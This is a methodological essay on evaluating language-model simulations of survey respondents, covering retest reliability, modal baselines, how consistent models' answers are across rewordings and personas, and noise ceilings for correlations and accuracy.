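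Normalised accuracy can also make a model look equally good on different groups of questions when it may not be. The researchers sorted 121 questions into three groups by how much people's true scores had changed over two years in the long panels. For the most stable third, people repeated 81.7% of their answers and the simulation with both sources predicted 74.7%. For the least stable third, the figures were 74.6% and 68.8%. The simulation was less accurate on both of the less stable groups than on the most stable one, and did worst on the middle third, at 67.5%. Its normalised accuracy, the ratio of its accuracy to people's own consistency, was about the same for all three groups, at 0.87 to 0.92. That doesn't show that the simulation was equally good on all three, because the modal baseline may be higher for some groups than for others.

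### Personality and games played for money

The personality questionnaire measures five broad traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. For each person, the researchers correlated the five predicted trait scores with the five real ones. The average correlation was 0.73 when the simulation used only demographics and 0.86 when it used interview and survey answers. When people retook the questionnaire, the average correlation between their first and second scores was 0.95.

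These correlations make the simulations look better than they are, because predicting the typical profile for everyone would also score well, as it would have with the teenagers' value profiles. The average error is more informative. On a scale from 1 to 5, predicting the sample average for everyone gives an error of 0.65, and so does the demographic simulation, despite its correlation of 0.73. Using interview and survey answers reduces the error to 0.47, about halfway to the average difference of 0.30 between people's own two sets of scores.

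Normalised values are especially hard to interpret here. Dividing the correlation of 0.86 by the correlation of 0.95 gives about 0.90, but the published normalised value is 1.00. The researchers probably calculated a ratio for each person before averaging, so people with very low retest correlations produced very large ratios that raised the average.

In the games, participants made choices such as how much money to share with a stranger or pay into a common pot. Simulations given detailed information about a person did not predict these choices more accurately. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for simulations given demographics, 0.29 for those given interview and survey answers, and 0.28 for predicting the sample average every time. When people made the choices again, their answers differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21.

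People were not very consistent in the games either. Among 200 participants the researchers examined more closely, only 53% of choices were the same two weeks later. The reported retest correlation for the games is as high as 0.90 mostly because it compares a person's choices across all five games, and some games lead nearly everyone to give more than others do. Within a single game, the correlation between people's first and second choices averaged 0.44. For the simulation with interview and survey answers, the same measure was 0.11.

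### A steady sample made up of changing people

The sample's overall distribution of answers barely moved in two weeks, even though people changed 21.2% of their individual answers. Park and colleagues checked this on 132 questions that the General Social Survey had also asked in 2022 and 2024. The total variation distance between the two sets of answers was 0.020, so moving 2% of the answers to other options would have made the distributions identical. About nine in ten of the changes must therefore have cancelled out. Chance would produce some of the remaining shift. If 21% of about a thousand people switched sides at random on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, the totals would typically move by about one percentage point.

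An older survey can predict a population's answers better than a simulation does, even when the simulation predicts individuals better. The 2022 General Social Survey interviewed different people two years earlier, yet its answer distributions were closer to the participants' than those of any simulation, at a distance of 0.071 compared with 0.106 for the simulation with both sources. But predicting the survey's most common answer for everyone matched only 56.3% of individual answers, compared with 71.8% for that simulation.

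A model can match the distribution of answers perfectly even if its answers carry no information about individuals. If 60% of people say yes and a model assigns yes to a random 60% of its simulated people, it will be right about 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them. Assigning yes to everyone would be right for 60% of them, but would put the share of yes answers at 100% instead of 60%.

### When the average answer beats the model

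Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues collected for building "digital twins", which are simulations of particular people. In four sessions, 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions on their personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and background. The last session repeated 88 questions from the earlier sessions, typically about four weeks later.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed the data using a reconstruction of the original accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives credit for near misses. People's second answers scored 81.6 against their first. A language model that had each person's earlier survey record, but not their answers to the target questions, scored 72.7. Predicting the average of other people's answers to each question scored 75.6.

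Dividing these scores by the human retest figure gives 89% for the language model and 93% for the item averages. On a scale where the item averages are 0% and the retest figure is 100%, the model scores −48%. Reporting only the 89% would make the digital twins look nearly as good as the people themselves.

Normalised accuracy can't reveal this failure, because dividing every score by the same number leaves their order and proportions unchanged. The accuracy score also mixes the ability to judge how people in general answer a question with the ability to tell people apart. Suppose three people answer 40, 50 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Predicting 50 for all of them gives an average error of 6.7 points and a score of about 93. A model that predicts 60, 70 and 80 is off by 20 points each time and scores 80, even though it gets the order of the three people and the differences between them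 exactly right. If people's retest score were 95, the normalised figures would be 98% for the constant prediction and 84% for the model.

This example also shows why a model that predicts people's answers less accurately than the average does may still capture differences between them. Its predictions may just be too high or too low overall. The comparison also somewhat favors the average, because it is calculated from real people's answers to the same question, and those answers don't exist when a question is new.

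### Measures that test whether a model can tell people apart

To separate the two abilities, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average human answer from both the real answers and the predictions, then squared the correlation between the remainders. Predicting the average for everyone earns no credit on this measure, because the predictions don't differ between people. With the averages removed, people's answers on the two occasions correlated at 0.612, which makes 61.2% the highest possible score under the true-score model. The digital twins scored 5.3%, so they captured about 9% of the predictable variation.

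Most of the predictable part consisted of people's reactions to particular questions. Only 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points came from a general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. The language model captured about a third of that tendency. It captured only a tenth of the question-specific part, compared with 58% for people's own earlier answers.

The predictions did contain some information about individuals. In a related set of studies with people from the same pool, the researchers reassigned each person's predictions to someone else 10,000 times, and the score fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%. Any benchmark with several questions per person could include this simple test.

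Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, found a similar weakness in Twin-2K-500. They combined a small number of human answers with a model's predictions to estimate the average answer to a question. Their method gives the predictions more weight when they track which people answer high and which answer low. The model agreed with people fairly well on average, but the best weight for its predictions was zero on 26 of 68 questions.

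Researchers can also ask a model for probabilities instead of a single answer. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between these probabilities and the actual outcome, so lower is better. If someone would say yes to a question 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% yes has an expected score of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% yes has an expected score of 0.60. A model therefore scores better when its forecast reflects the person's indecision, whereas exact matching gives both forecasts the same credit. Park and colleagues found that the models' scores were 3% better with demographics than those from always forecasting the sample's own distribution of answers, 21% better with interviews, and 28% better with interviews and survey answers.

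Poor results on such a test may come from the information given to the model rather than from the model itself. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 14 models that output probabilities a profile of each of 100 Lithuanian employees, with details such as age, education and position. All 14 predicted the employees' answers about their work less accurately than the answer frequencies of other respondents did. But a regression trained on real people with the same profile information improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%, so the profiles contained very little that could help predict the answers.

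Demographic information has the same limitation for questions about values. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four language models only demographic information about respondents to the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. They compared the models with simple predictors fitted to other people's answers, including a table of the most common answer in each demographic group. No model beat the strongest of these predictors on either survey, and on the World Values Survey the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. Chen and colleagues argue that individual accuracy can't be interpreted without such a comparison.

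### Individuals or typical answers

The two main studies of whether simulations capture individuals differ more in their conclusions than in their results. Park and colleagues describe their simulations as "person-specific", while Ahn and colleagues conclude that the ones they tested mostly reproduce average answers.

The two studies can be roughly compared by squaring the correlation between predictions and answers and dividing by the retest correlation. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park's simulation with interview and survey answers correlated with people's answers at 0.64, and people's retest correlation was 0.76. It therefore captured about 54% of the predictable differences between people (0.64² / 0.76), compared with about 9% for the digital twins. In Park's games, the same model with the same information about the same people captured about 3%.

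The kind of question seems to explain much of this difference. In a check on 200 participants, people had stated or implied their answers to 41% of the survey questions in their interviews, but the interviews gave a basis for inferring their choices in only 5.5% of the games. In Twin-2K-500, the model captured about a quarter of the question-specific differences on ten questions about people's own support for policies. It captured less than 1% on 29 questions outside the policy task, even though people's answers to them were nearly as stable.

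The choice of language model probably matters less. GPT-4o, which is much older than Claude Opus 5.5, predicted 68.3% of the survey answers in Park's data when given both sources, nine points above the modal baseline. In the studies related to Twin-2K-500, newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were no better than GPT-4.1 at telling people apart. But nobody has reported running Park's strongest model on Twin-2K-500, so the model may still explain some of the gap.

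Ahn and colleagues trained a simple regression on the same survey records, together with other people's answers to each target question. It scored 15.4% on their measure, compared with 5.3% for the language model. The records therefore contained more information about individuals than the language model used, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain the model's score either. The regression did have an advantage, because it was fitted to data showing how other people's records were related to their answers.

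Park's simulations also rely to some extent on typical answers. One test compared them with a simulation of a generic person about whom the model knew nothing. The simulation based on demographics agreed with the generic person 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time. The simulation based on interview and survey answers was closer to the real person, agreeing with them 73% of the time and with the generic person 64%. But it matched the demographic simulation on 69% of answers, while real people's second answers matched the demographic simulation on only 60%. Attitudes in the simulation were also too closely tied to political ideology, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the participants.

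The results are weaker for the survey questions closest to values. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each kind of question.

| Questions about | People's retest | Interview and survey answers | Interview | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and social class | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Political attitudes and voting | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
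| Social and moral attitudes | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

People were about as consistent on social and moral attitudes as on facts about their lives, but the interview improved the model's predictions much less for attitudes. A two-hour interview about someone's life may not cover euthanasia or divorce law, and only 24% of the attitude questions had answers stated or implied in the transcript. Adding the person's answers to other attitude questions helped considerably. This suggests that the model succeeds partly by using patterns in which opinions usually go together, which conventional statistical methods can also use. A standard machine-learning method trained on other participants' survey answers was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the language model. The language model's advantage was that it could predict a person's answer to a question without anyone else's answers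 to it.

The fine-tuned model's 75.2% did depend on having those answers, so it is a poor guide to performance on new questions. Ahn and colleagues found that two other fine-tuned models captured less of people's question-specific reactions than the same models had before fine-tuning. A third, trained on 170 social science experiments, scored 7.6% on their measure for those experiments but only 0.7% for 40 it had not seen.

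Five members of Park's team have a commercial interest in how well simulations perform. Three founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, a fourth holds shares in it, and a fifth co-founded another simulation company. The team designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. Many of their published comparisons are unfavourable to simulations, including those on the games and the one in which the old survey beat every simulation on distributions.

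A better test for values would use questions unlike any the model had seen the person answer. Researchers could ask Park's participants new moral dilemmas twice and calculate, for each dilemma, how well the model's predictions separate the people who approve from those who don't. If the interview improved these predictions as much as it improves predictions of facts about people's lives, that would be strong evidence that the model had learned something about each person's values.

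## How consistent AI models are when questioned as people are

Given the same prompt again, most recent AI models repeat their answers at least as closely as people do. The models' answers can still shift when the wording, language or layout of the questions changes, so a model's measured consistency depends on whether the test repeats the exact prompt or varies it.

### What asking a model again can mean

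A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and software then picks one at random according to these probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the model might give "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%. Repeating the prompt in a new session draws again from the same probabilities. This is very close to Lazarsfeld's story about Mr. Brown, because the model has no memory of being asked before. Researchers can sometimes read the probabilities directly and calculate the true score instead of estimating it.

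How often the answer changes depends on a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the two possible answers have probabilities of 70% and 30%, two draws will differ 26% of the time at T = 0.5, 42% at T = 1 and 48% at T = 2. At T = 0 the software always picks the most likely answer, so a model split 51 to 49 gives the same answer every time, just as one split 99 to 1 does.

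| Way of asking again | Nearest human counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| New sample from the same prompt | Repeating a question within one survey | People may remember their first answer |
| Reworded question | Giving one person both wordings | People may notice that the questions match |
| Options reordered or relabelled | Shuffling the options between askings | Models may favour a letter whatever it stands for |
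| Translated question | Interviewing a bilingual person twice | The translation may change the question |
| Same question within a longer conversation | Asking after other questions or a discussion | The model can still read every earlier word |

The closest human comparison to sampling a model again on the same question is probably the 23% of respondents who chose differently when Jenke and King repeated a question within one survey. Retesting people after two weeks has no exact equivalent for models, because memory, passing moods and real changes of view can affect a person's second answer but not a new sample from a model.

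Reliability is measured across a group of respondents, so asking a single model the same question 100 times can show how stable its answers are, but not how reliable. To get a reliability figure, researchers give the model personas, short descriptions of different people, and treat each one as a respondent. The figure then depends partly on how much the model's answers vary between personas.

### Rewording, relabelling and translation

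In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) compared models, including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with 165 people. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions, including rewordings and translations, on topics from euthanasia to Thanksgiving. Of the people, 81 answered several rewordings of the same question, and 84 answered different questions about one topic.

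The measure of inconsistency is 0 when all the answers match and 0.46 when they split evenly between supporting and opposing something. On related questions, people averaged 0.29 and Llama 3 averaged 0.19. The larger models were also at least as consistent as people across rewordings of the same question. Llama 3 was inconsistent on some of the same topics as people. It scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, but 0 on women's rights.

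The measure favours the models, because Moore and colleagues used the models' probabilities but had only single answers from people. A model that goes from 55% yes to 45% yes scores close to zero for inconsistency, even though its most likely answer has changed, while a person who switches from yes to no scores the maximum. Consistency across related questions isn't always desirable, since someone may think euthanasia is wrong but want it to be legal.

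Later work found models less consistent. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, asked ten open models questions such as how important family is in their lives. They varied the style of the prompt, reversed the order of the options and replaced letter labels with others, such as numbers. These changes should make no difference, but the answers shifted considerably, whether the researchers used the probability of the option's label, scored the whole answer or let the model write freely. Model size may partly explain the conflict with the 2024 results, as most of the ten models were much smaller than Llama 3 70B. Questions with several graded options also leave more room for small changes than a choice between supporting and opposing.

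Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested whether translating a questionnaire changed the answers of 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had it answer 68 questions about change at work, engagement and performance as those employees. For 30 of the profiles, they compared answers to the Lithuanian and English versions. The average answer to a question differed by 0.26 points between languages, on five- or seven-point scales, compared with 0.05 points between two runs in the same language. The difference between languages ranged from 0.13 points for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.80 for a version of Grok 4.1. No bilingual employees took both versions, so part of the difference may come from the translation.

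Models' answers also shifted when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė split the questionnaire into 12 separate prompts, so that a model could no longer see its answers to the other parts. They tested five of the models this way and measured the shift in each scale's scores relative to how much it varied between personas. The average was 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick, while chance alone would produce about 0.15 with 30 personas. Models seem to use their earlier answers as a guide to later ones, and a long conversation could have a similar effect. Moore and colleagues warned that long conversations might change models' answers dramatically, but did not test this.

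### Simulated employees questioned twenty times

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also ran a retest in which 31 models answered 20 times for each of the same 30 profiles. They calculated the intraclass correlation of the scale scores, which here is the share of variance that comes from differences between profiles rather than between repeats. It ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and three other models, with a median of 0.87. Their comparison figure for people was 0.78, pooled from published retests, and 23 of the 31 models matched or exceeded it.

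They conclude that most models are at least as reliable as a person surveyed twice, but the design can't establish this, because the Lithuanian employees answered only once and the 0.78 comes from other people. The result also may not apply to values, since the scales measure attitudes to work.

Answers to one statement, "I don't like changes", help to explain the high figures. When a typical model answered 20 times as the same persona, on a scale from 1 to 5, its answers had a standard deviation of 0.21. The average answers for different personas had a standard deviation of 0.55, which gives a reliability of about 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.21²) = 0.87. The real employees' answers had a standard deviation of 0.83. If their reliability on this item were 0.78, their error would have a standard deviation of 0.83 × √0.22 = 0.39. So the typical model's answers probably varied less than a person's would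 when the question was repeated, but its personas also differed less from one another than people do.

GPT-5.4 mini answered 2 in 552 of its 560 draws on this statement. It hardly ever contradicted itself, but its answers also hardly differed between personas, which left almost no variance for a reliability figure to measure. Its overall reliability of 0.67 is below the human figure, which could make the model look inconsistent.

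The models answered consistently, but their answers often didn't match those of the real employees. Their average answers for each persona correlated at only 0.05 with the employees' own answers. The models' averages correlated at −0.72 with how relevant the employees considered the current changes, whereas the employees' own answers correlated with relevance at only −0.14. One 29-year-old woman rated the changes as highly relevant but reported the strongest dislike of change in the group, a 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 2 for her all 20 times.

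### Personas compared with a ten-day human retest

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) has a better human comparison, because people had answered the same questions twice. In an earlier study, 622 Americans gave their views on 14 statements about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most answered again ten days later. Bang's team gave three models personas with the respondents' age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. They divided each model's reliability by the correlation between people's answers ten days apart, so a score of 1 means the model was as reliable as people.

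| Model | Reliability | Correlation between unrelated issues | Spread of views within a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.62 | 1.73 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.09 | 2.80 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1.38 | 4.65 | 0.41 |

All the figures are relative to people, whose correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 depending on how partisan they were, so a score of 1.38 implies a correlation of about 0.9 or more. The reliability figures for Qwen and Gemma were calculated after an adjustment that matched the overall share of each answer to a human sample, while the figure for GPT-6.1-Sol was calculated before it.

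The more consistently a model answered, the more its personas resembled party stereotypes. Exaggerating the gap between Democrats and Republicans raises reliability because it increases the differences between personas. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but these results show that a poor simulation can still have a high reliability score.

Bang and colleagues tried common remedies for stereotyping, such as raising the temperature, telling the model that people hold mixed views, and adding life stories. With the settings they selected, Qwen's standard personas were only 33–59% as reliable as people. Between 14.9% and 18.1% of the personas' answers crossed the midpoint of the scale from one asking to the next, compared with 8.1% of people's answers over ten days. Sharpening the probabilities, the opposite of raising the temperature, brought reliability up to 93–99% of the human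 level, but it also pushed the personas in each party towards the same typical answers.

The researchers' own method gives each persona lasting differences by describing in the prompt how closely it follows politics, how important six values are to it, and where its views depart from its party's. On Qwen, these personas were 95% as reliable as people, and 7.4% of their answers crossed the midpoint. When the questions were reworded the second time, reliability fell to 83% of the human same-wording figure, still well above the 32 to 44% for standard personas. But the score partly measures how closely the model follows a description, because the prompt restates the persona's leanings on every topic each time, whereas people have to remember or reconstruct theirs.

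### Whether answers about different values fit together

A model could give the same answers every time and still combine values in ways that people rarely do. People who value independence also tend to value novelty and to care less about conformity. Schwartz arranges values in a circle based on such patterns, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tested whether models' answers follow this pattern. Six older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, answered a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire 300 times under each of several prompts. The researchers drew a map of 19 values for each model and prompt, placing values close together if their scores rose and fell together. They measured how far each map was from a map based on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, with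 0 meaning a perfect match.

With plain instructions, the distances ranged from 0.42 to 0.92. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first, although people rank it 16th, and caring for those close to them 18th, although people rank it first. The models also answered inconsistently on items that measure the same value. The distances fell to between 0.10 and 0.23 when the prompt told the model to answer as someone with one value, such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". The models generally scored that value highest and gave lower scores to values further from it around the circle.

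So the models had learned which values usually go together, but the human pattern appeared because the prompts made the respondents differ from one another. With plain instructions, the 300 runs differed by little more than chance, so there was little reason to expect human-like correlations between values.

Newer models given personas tend to have the opposite problem, giving answers that are too consistent with each other. In the Lithuanian questionnaire, 4 of 12 pairs of related scales (33%) were too closely linked in the real employees' answers to count as distinct. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that an average of 67% of pairs were too closely linked in the simulated employees' answers.

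### What greater steadiness could mean

A model that repeats its answers more often than people do may have firmer values. If so, its answers should stay the same when the layout and wording of the questions change, and its choices should match its answers. Shen and colleagues tested whether models' choices match their answers by writing situations to go with value questions. In one, a character's spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in, and the character can agree or propose assisted living nearby. The models' ratings of such actions were only weakly related to their answers about values. Together with the effects of relabelling, this is evidence against firm values in those models, though the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. To compare models with people, researchers would have to give people the same situations, since people don't always act on their stated values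 either.

Another possibility is that the model has less inner conflict to report. People often waver because different considerations come to mind on different days. A new session with a model starts from the same text, so no new event or mood favours the other side. The model might still be close to changing its answer. Researchers can check this by looking at the probability it gives each answer, or by adding an argument for the other side and seeing how far the answer moves. Llama 3's inconsistency on euthanasia suggests that models can be divided on topics that divide people, perhaps because their training texts contain opposing views.

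The answers may also be consistent only because they vary little, whatever the question. Shen and colleagues point out that a method that gave every option equal probability on every question would be perfectly robust but meaningless. Researchers can detect this problem by making a change that should alter the answers and checking whether it does.

In the Lithuanian study, all 31 retested models tended to reverse their answers when a statement was reversed. The average correlation was −0.52, though GPT-5.4 mini's was only −0.08. Changing a persona from manager to non-manager, or vice versa, moved the persona's scores by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the 0.46 difference between real managers and other employees. Most models' answers therefore depended on the content.

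But the models used too little of the scale. The standard deviation of a persona's answers across all the questions was 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for a real employee. Telling six of the models to use the whole scale and vary their answers like a real person raised the figure from 0.82 to 0.99. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that simulated security specialists gave consistent answers that varied less than real specialists' answers and clustered near the middle. The study compared the models' answers with those of only six individual specialists, but also with the overall results of other surveys of practitioners.

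The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Firm values | Little conflict in the prompt | Narrow answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel the options | Same answer | Usually the same answer | Same answer, or one that follows the label |
| Add a good argument for the other side | Small change | Large change | Small change |
| Reverse the statement | Answer reverses | Answer reverses | Small change |
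| Offer a choice in a real situation | Choice matches the answer | Choice depends on the details | Choice is unrelated to the answer |

For simulated respondents, narrowness is currently the best-supported explanation, because their answers vary too little within parties and across the scale. There is less evidence about models answering as themselves. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run all four tests on the same model and on people.

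### When a model is less steady than people

Random variation between samples largely cancels out in an average, so an inconsistent model could still estimate a population's overall opinion well. It is much less suitable for simulating individuals over time. A simulated panel using Qwen's standard personas would show about twice as many people switching sides as the real ten-day panel did, and an analyst could mistake the extra switching for a real change in opinion.

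Researchers can reduce this variation by averaging repeated answers, because a model can answer many times without remembering the earlier ones. Suppose people's answers ten days apart correlate at 0.67 and a persona is 52% as reliable, as one set of Qwen's standard personas was. A single answer then has a reliability of about 0.35, and the average of four has a reliability of about 0.68, roughly the human level. Repeating the same prompt won't remove a preference for option A or for a particular wording, so researchers also have to average over different orders and wordings.

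Moore and colleagues note that researchers may want a model's answers to vary when it simulates a whole population. If a model's answer is yes in 60% of samples, it poorly simulates a person with a settled view, but it may accurately represent a country split 60 to 40. This variation is harder to defend when people ask a model for advice, because two people with the same dilemma could get opposite recommendations by chance.

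## Setting a human baseline when people are inconsistent

The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach against people's inconsistent answers. It is usually higher than the score people get when they answer the same questions again. A benchmark that treats this retest score as the maximum can therefore make a model look closer to the ceiling than it is.

### The ceiling for correlations

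Suppose a model's prediction for each person is exactly that person's true score, T, and we correlate the predictions with one set of answers, X = T + E. Error is unrelated to true scores, so the covariance of T and X is simply var(T), and

correlation = var(T) / (sd(T) × sd(X)) = sd(T) / sd(X) = √reliability

where sd is the standard deviation. The retest correlation estimates reliability. In the study by Park and colleagues, people's answers to survey questions with ordered options correlated at 0.76 over two weeks, so a perfect predictor would correlate with one set of answers at √0.76, or 0.87. It would beat people's own earlier answers because those contain error too.

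This ceiling applies to models that predict only what is stable over the interval. A model with information about someone's mood on the day could exceed it by predicting some of the variation that the formula counts as error.

Many benchmarks compare a model with the average of several raters. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the correlations to expect from a perfect model and from a human rater. If the average has reliability R, a model that predicts the true scores perfectly correlates with it at √R. A new human rater, whose scores have a lower reliability r, correlates with it at only √(r × R). Uto calls this the "human-like ceiling". It is a sensible target for a model that will replace one rater, but a good model can exceed it.

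The table compares these figures for two kinds of test. The essay scores are Uto's averages over six traits, such as grammar, in a collection of essays by English learners. The essay model is based on BERT, an early language model. The speech scores come from *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026), which tested an automatic scorer of learners' fluency.

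| Agreement between | Essays, 2 raters each | Speech, about 80 raters each |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| One rater and the average | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| The model and the average | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| A perfect predictor and the average | 0.82 | 0.99 |

The speech figures are correlations. The essay figures are a form of kappa that is close to a correlation when both sets of scores have the same mean and spread.

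*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed that agreement between annotators approximates the upper limit for a classifier. Both models in the table exceed that supposed limit, but the essay model did slightly worse than a typical rater would, and both were well below a perfect predictor. The "single-human ceiling" in Uehara's title is also one rater's score. The speech scorer agreed with the average better than 81% of the raters did, but it reached only 83% of the real ceiling.

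A single speech rater has a reliability of about 0.37, so by the Spearman-Brown formula the ceiling would be 0.86 with five raters and 0.96 with twenty.

Cumlin (2026), in *RHO-PERFECT*, gives a version of the ceiling for data in which some items have more ratings, or more disagreement, than others:

ceiling = √((V − N) / V)

V is the variance of the items' average ratings. To get N, the researcher divides the variance of each item's ratings by the number of ratings, then averages the results. If V is 1.0 and every item has four ratings with a variance of 1.2, then N is 0.3 and the ceiling is √0.7, or 0.84. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

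The squared ceiling should equal the correlation between the average ratings of two similar panels. Cumlin tested this by splitting raters into halves. The predicted correlation for film ratings was 0.734, and the actual correlation was 0.728. For one set of speech recordings, the figures were 0.258 and 0.297. Cumlin then applied the formula to a model that rates sound quality. Overall, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with people's ratings, and the ceiling was 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.39, and the ceiling was 0.70. Noisy ratings explain part of that drop, but the model also fell much further below its ceiling on those recordings.

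Splitting raters can't reveal errors they all share. Uto notes that shared bias makes the real ceiling lower than the formula suggests for a model that predicts true scores. But a model trained on the same raters' labels may learn their bias and match their labels more closely as a result. If every rater scores long replies too highly, a model that does the same will beat one that judges length correctly.

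### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

The psychologist Charles Spearman devised a correction that estimates how strongly two measures would correlate if neither contained random error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Park's team applied this correction to their best simulation without fine-tuning, and its correlation with people's answers rose from 0.64 to 0.74. Nearly all of the increase came from correcting for people's inconsistency, since dividing 0.64 by the square root of their retest correlation (0.76) gives 0.73. Dividing by 0.76 itself is an easy mistake that would raise the result to 0.84 and give a perfect predictor an impossible correlation of 1.15.

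Researchers also have to decide whether to correct for randomness in the model. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained ten versions of each of several models to predict how authentic images look to people. They used the agreement between versions as the model's reliability and lowered the ceiling to √(human reliability × model reliability). This is reasonable for studying what a type of model can learn. But a user who asks a model for advice gets one answer, random variation included, so a score for that use should correct only for inconsistency in the human answers.

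The correction is unstable when reliability is low. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.50 and the researcher corrects only for unreliability in the human answers. If the reliability of those answers is between 0.7 and 0.9, the corrected correlation is between 0.53 and 0.60. If it is between 0.3 and 0.5, the corrected correlation is between 0.71 and 0.91.

Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, show how inaccurate correlations can be after they are corrected for measurement noise. They simulated tests of how well people suppress an automatic response, which are much noisier than most value scales. The true correlation between two tests was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% of them were above 1.

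Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* explains that related errors can raise a correlation as well as lower it. For example, a model that reads someone's earlier survey answers might pick up their habit of ticking high numbers. If the answers it has to predict reflect the same habit, the observed correlation may already overstate how well the model captures the person's values, and the correction would raise it further. A benchmark should therefore report the uncorrected correlation next to its ceiling, with a margin of error for each, and treat the corrected figure as a rough guide.

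### The ceiling for yes-or-no answers

A perfect predictor can also beat a person's own earlier answers on accuracy, as the kidney choices showed. If someone says yes 90% of the time, their answers on two occasions match 82% of the time, but always predicting yes is right 90% of the time.

The following derivation assumes that each person has a fixed probability of saying yes to a question and that their answers on different occasions are independent. If m is the probability of a person's more common answer, their retest agreement is a = m² + (1 − m)². Solving for m gives the best accuracy any predictor could reach for that person:

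m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

For a group, the ceiling is the average of m, which can differ between groups with the same overall retest agreement. In Park's study, that agreement was 79.5%. Suppose for simplicity that all the questions were yes-or-no. If everyone were equally inconsistent, the formula would give a ceiling of 88.4%. If instead 59% of people never changed their answers and the other 41% answered by tossing a coin, retest agreement would still be 79.5% (59% plus half of 41%), but the ceiling would fall to 79.5%, because nobody can predict a coin toss more than half the time.

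On a graph of m against a, the formula is a curve from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) that bulges above the straight line between those points. A group in which everyone is equally unsteady lies on the curve, and a group made up only of coin-tossers and perfectly steady people lies on the line. Every other mixture falls between the curve and the line.

With more than two options per question, the top of the range rises to at most √0.795, or 89.2%, while the bottom stays the same. Park's best simulation without fine-tuning therefore covered between 45% and 67% of the distance from the modal baseline to the ceiling. The 67% from the earlier comparison with people's retest agreement is the most favourable of these estimates.

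Asking more people the same question twice won't narrow the range of possible values for the ceiling. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) prove in *Learning Populations of Parameters* that t yes-or-no answers per person give information only about the first t moments of the distribution of p, each person's probability of saying yes. Two answers per person therefore reveal only the group's average p and average p², however many people take part. The ceiling depends on the average distance between p and one half, which those two averages don't determine.

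Even a third wave may not distinguish a mix of steady people and coin-tossers from a group in which everyone is equally unsteady. If yes and no are equally common in both groups, each sequence of three answers will be as frequent in one group as in the other. On such a question, Converse's three-wave test can't distinguish his two-group model from a public in which everyone wavers a little. Asking a fourth time would reveal the difference.

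| Answers over four askings | 59% steady, 41% tossing a coin | Everyone equally unsteady |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 64% | 61% |
| Three of one, one of the other | 21% | 33% |
| Two of each | 15% | 6% |

The ceiling depends on these assumptions. It will look too high if people remember and repeat their first answers, and too low for answers given on a single day if people really change their minds between waves.

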